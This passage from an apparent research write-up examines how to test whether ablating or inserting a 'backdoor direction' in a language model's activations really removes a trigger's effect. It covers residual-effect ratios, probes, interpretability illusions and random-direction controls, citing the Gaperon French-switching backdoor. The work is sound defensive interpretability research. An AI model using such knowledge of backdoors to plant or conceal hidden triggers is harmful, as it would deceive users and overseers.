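After the ablation, the researcher lets the model run on and compares its later activations with those of the ordinary run. At layer $\ell$, the remaining share of the trigger's effect is

$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\lVert h'_\ell - h_{o,\ell} \rVert}{\lVert h_{t,\ell} - h_{o,\ell} \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means the activation has fully returned to its value in the ordinary run, and 1 means it is as far away as before. Ordinary runs with different fake triggers also produce somewhat different activations, so the distance between two such runs gives a baseline.

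A high value of $\rho_\ell$ doesn't by itself refute convergence, because information stays in the residual stream until a later component cancels it, even if no later component uses it. Wu and colleagues cite earlier findings that activations can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little or no effect on a model's predictions. To test whether the remainder matters, the researcher can compare the model's output after replacing the whole vector with $h_o$ to its output after replacing only the component along $r$. A large difference means that the remainder still affects the output.

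The researcher can also recalculate the mean shift in the edited model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* notes that one can calculate a backdoor direction before and after defending an image classifier. The mean shift will be close to zero at the edited layer by construction. If a large shift reappears several layers later, the model has rebuilt some response to the trigger from the remainder or from other positions.

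A linear probe at the edited layer will fail because the edit makes the two means equal, so a fair test uses a non-linear probe there or a new probe in a later layer. A successful probe is not enough evidence on its own, because the trigger is visible in the prompt and even a model without a backdoor may represent the difference between two Latin phrases.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* handles a comparable problem well, using a probe that predicts from Llama-3.3-70B's activations, before it responds, whether the model will answer a request or ask for clarification. The probe reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on a small Llama model that never wrote those responses reaches 0.72, which means that much of the accuracy comes from the prompts themselves. The paper also shuffled the labels 200 times and reran the whole procedure each time, to check that the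 accuracy did not come from fitting a probe with 8,192 inputs to only 100 examples. For a backdoor, the equivalent of the small-model baseline is a probe that distinguishes real from fake triggers using the activations of a model trained on the same data without the poison.

Last, the researcher can compare the answers by calculating KL divergence, as Chapagain and colleagues do for classifiers, but between the edited model's output with the trigger and the backdoored model's output without it. This would directly test whether the edit achieves the aim that Kim and colleagues set for removal. The re-evaluation of Yu and colleagues' vector does part of this test by grading answers. A return of the normal answer is better evidence for convergence than a low ASR, but it should come with a low $\rho_\ell$ or a failed probe.

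### Inserting the direction, and keeping only the direction

Two interventions test whether $r$ is sufficient to produce the payload. In one, the researcher takes an ordinary run and inserts only the triggered component along $r$. In the other, the researcher takes a triggered run and restores everything except that component to ordinary values. At the edited layer and position, both give exactly the same vector:

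$$h_o + r\,r^\top (h_t - h_o)$$

The runs differ only at the other positions, which contain the fake trigger in the ordinary run and still contain the real one in the triggered run. If the payload appears only in the triggered run, later heads must need something else from the trigger tokens. If the researcher makes the replacement at every position, the two tests become identical.

Removing a direction can stop the payload even when inserting it doesn't start the payload. Suppose a neuron starts the payload only when the components along $r$ and another direction $s$ both exceed 1, and the trigger raises each from 0 to 2. Removing $r$ stops the payload, but inserting $r$ into a run without the trigger does nothing, because the component along $s$ is still 0. Here $r$ is necessary but carries only part of the signal. Conversely, if $r$ and another direction can each start the payload alone,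 inserting $r$ produces it, but removing $r$ may not stop it because the other direction can still start it.

In Karayalçin and colleagues' experiments, adding the mean difference to every token at one selected layer made the model assign 93.7% of ordinary images to the target class, but subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label for only 53.8%. A triggered image can escape the target class and still get a wrong label, so these measures are not exact opposites, but they show that one can't infer either result from the other.

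The strength of the insertion also matters. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Llama asked for clarification on 40% of the test prompts without any intervention. Adding the fitted direction at increasing strengths raised the rate to 50%, 60% and 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 16%, 4% and 0%. At the strongest setting, the added vector was about as long as a typical activation at that layer. The responses stayed fluent, but a change that large may exceed anything that occurs naturally. Inserting the value from a matched triggered run avoids this problem.

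As with ablation, success near the output is weak evidence, because a direction there may only encode "write French". In Gaperon, the informative place to test is soon after layer 7.

### How an intervention can work through an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues describe a deeper problem they call an interpretability illusion. Intervening along a direction can change the output as if it had changed a signal, even though the signal is unchanged.

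Their example is a small network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden entries:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The third entry carries the signal. The first entry varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Let $x = 1$ stand for a triggered input and $x = 0$ for an ordinary one. Ablating the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected entry with the dormant one, changes the triggered activation from (1,0,1) to (0.5,−0.5,1). The output is then $2 \times (-0.5) + 1 = 0$, the same as for an ordinary input. This is purely disruption, because the third entry is still 1 and the ablation has used the variation in the disconnected entry to activate the dormant one, which cancels the signal at the output.

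The illusory direction passes many of the tests above. The component along $v$ is ordinarily zero in this example, so setting it to its ordinary value has the same effect as removing it. Inserting the triggered component into an ordinary run gives (0.5,0.5,0) and an output of 1, so the direction seems sufficient as well as necessary. Measuring the network's internal activations exposes the illusion. After $v$ is removed, the triggered activation keeps 87% of its distance from the ordinary one, and a probe can still read the trigger from the third entry. $v$ accounts for only a quarter of the squared length of what the input wrote.

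Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which as a whole contributes almost nothing to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then replaced the component along each direction with its value from a sentence with the names reversed. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the logit difference. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone on average, and a reduction above 100% means it has reversed.

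| What they replaced | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole activation does not help. In the residual stream, the effect survives both checks. (No direction there is disconnected from all later components, so they defined "disconnected" relative to the three heads known to read the signal.)

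Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the intervention at that position. Most backdoor directions in this literature come from there. A difference-in-means direction also has no part along a dormant direction, because the average activation along a dormant direction is the same with and without the trigger. In the small network, the mean shift is (1,0,1), and removing it clears the third entry as intended. This protection applies only at the layer and positions where the researcher calculated the direction. It doesn't cover directions learned through training, such as SAE features, or NEEDLE's protected edit, which changes activations along a different direction from the one it removes.

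Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They accept that such directions are common but regard them as facts about how a network represents information. They argue in part that removing the disconnected part is an unreliable test. In the small network, the third entry carries the signal, yet it keeps only 20% of its effect in this test. That figure assumes the remaining part is not rescaled to length one. With rescaling, both the third entry and the illusory direction keep their full effect, so the test can't separate the two in this network either way.

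Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP result too weak to interpret, because only 4.2% of the answers changed. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer. For a backdoor with many weak heads, this is a reasonable argument for measuring logit differences alongside ASR. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to an experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way could simply produce one particular answer.

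Makelov and colleagues concede that their MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel. They find this unlikely, partly because they could still find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later became a co-author of the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The revised abstract of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to intervening on subspaces. The dispute is mainly about what to call the effect, and neither side treats a change in the output as sufficient evidence of how the unmodified model works.

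### Controls with random directions

Ablating any direction changes a model slightly, so every test above needs a comparison with directions unrelated to the trigger. *From Behavior to Mechanism* gives a good example, although it does not concern a backdoor. The table shows how many of the 50 test responses asked for clarification in each of the paper's two prompt splits.

| | No ablation | Fitted direction | Random direction |
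|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second split | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The same prompts went through all three conditions, so changes in individual responses can also be counted. In the first split, the fitted direction stopped 14 clarifying questions and caused 2 new ones. In the second, it stopped 18 and caused none. A general disturbance would more likely have changed responses both ways, stopping some questions and causing others.

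The control is still weaker than it could be. The random vector has the same length as the fitted one, but removing it may change the activation much less. In 8,192 dimensions, an activation typically has only about 1% of its length along a random direction, and it may have much more along a fitted one. The paper also used random directions only for ablation, so its insertion results have no random control.

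A backdoor study could improve on this by removing equally large components along random directions, as Kim and colleagues did to test their refusal directions. It could also ablate the mean difference between two unrelated sets of prompts, such as questions about cats and questions about dogs. The model's activations actually vary along that direction, so it is a harder test than a random one. If removing it also stopped the switch to French, the same result from removing $r$ would be much less informative.
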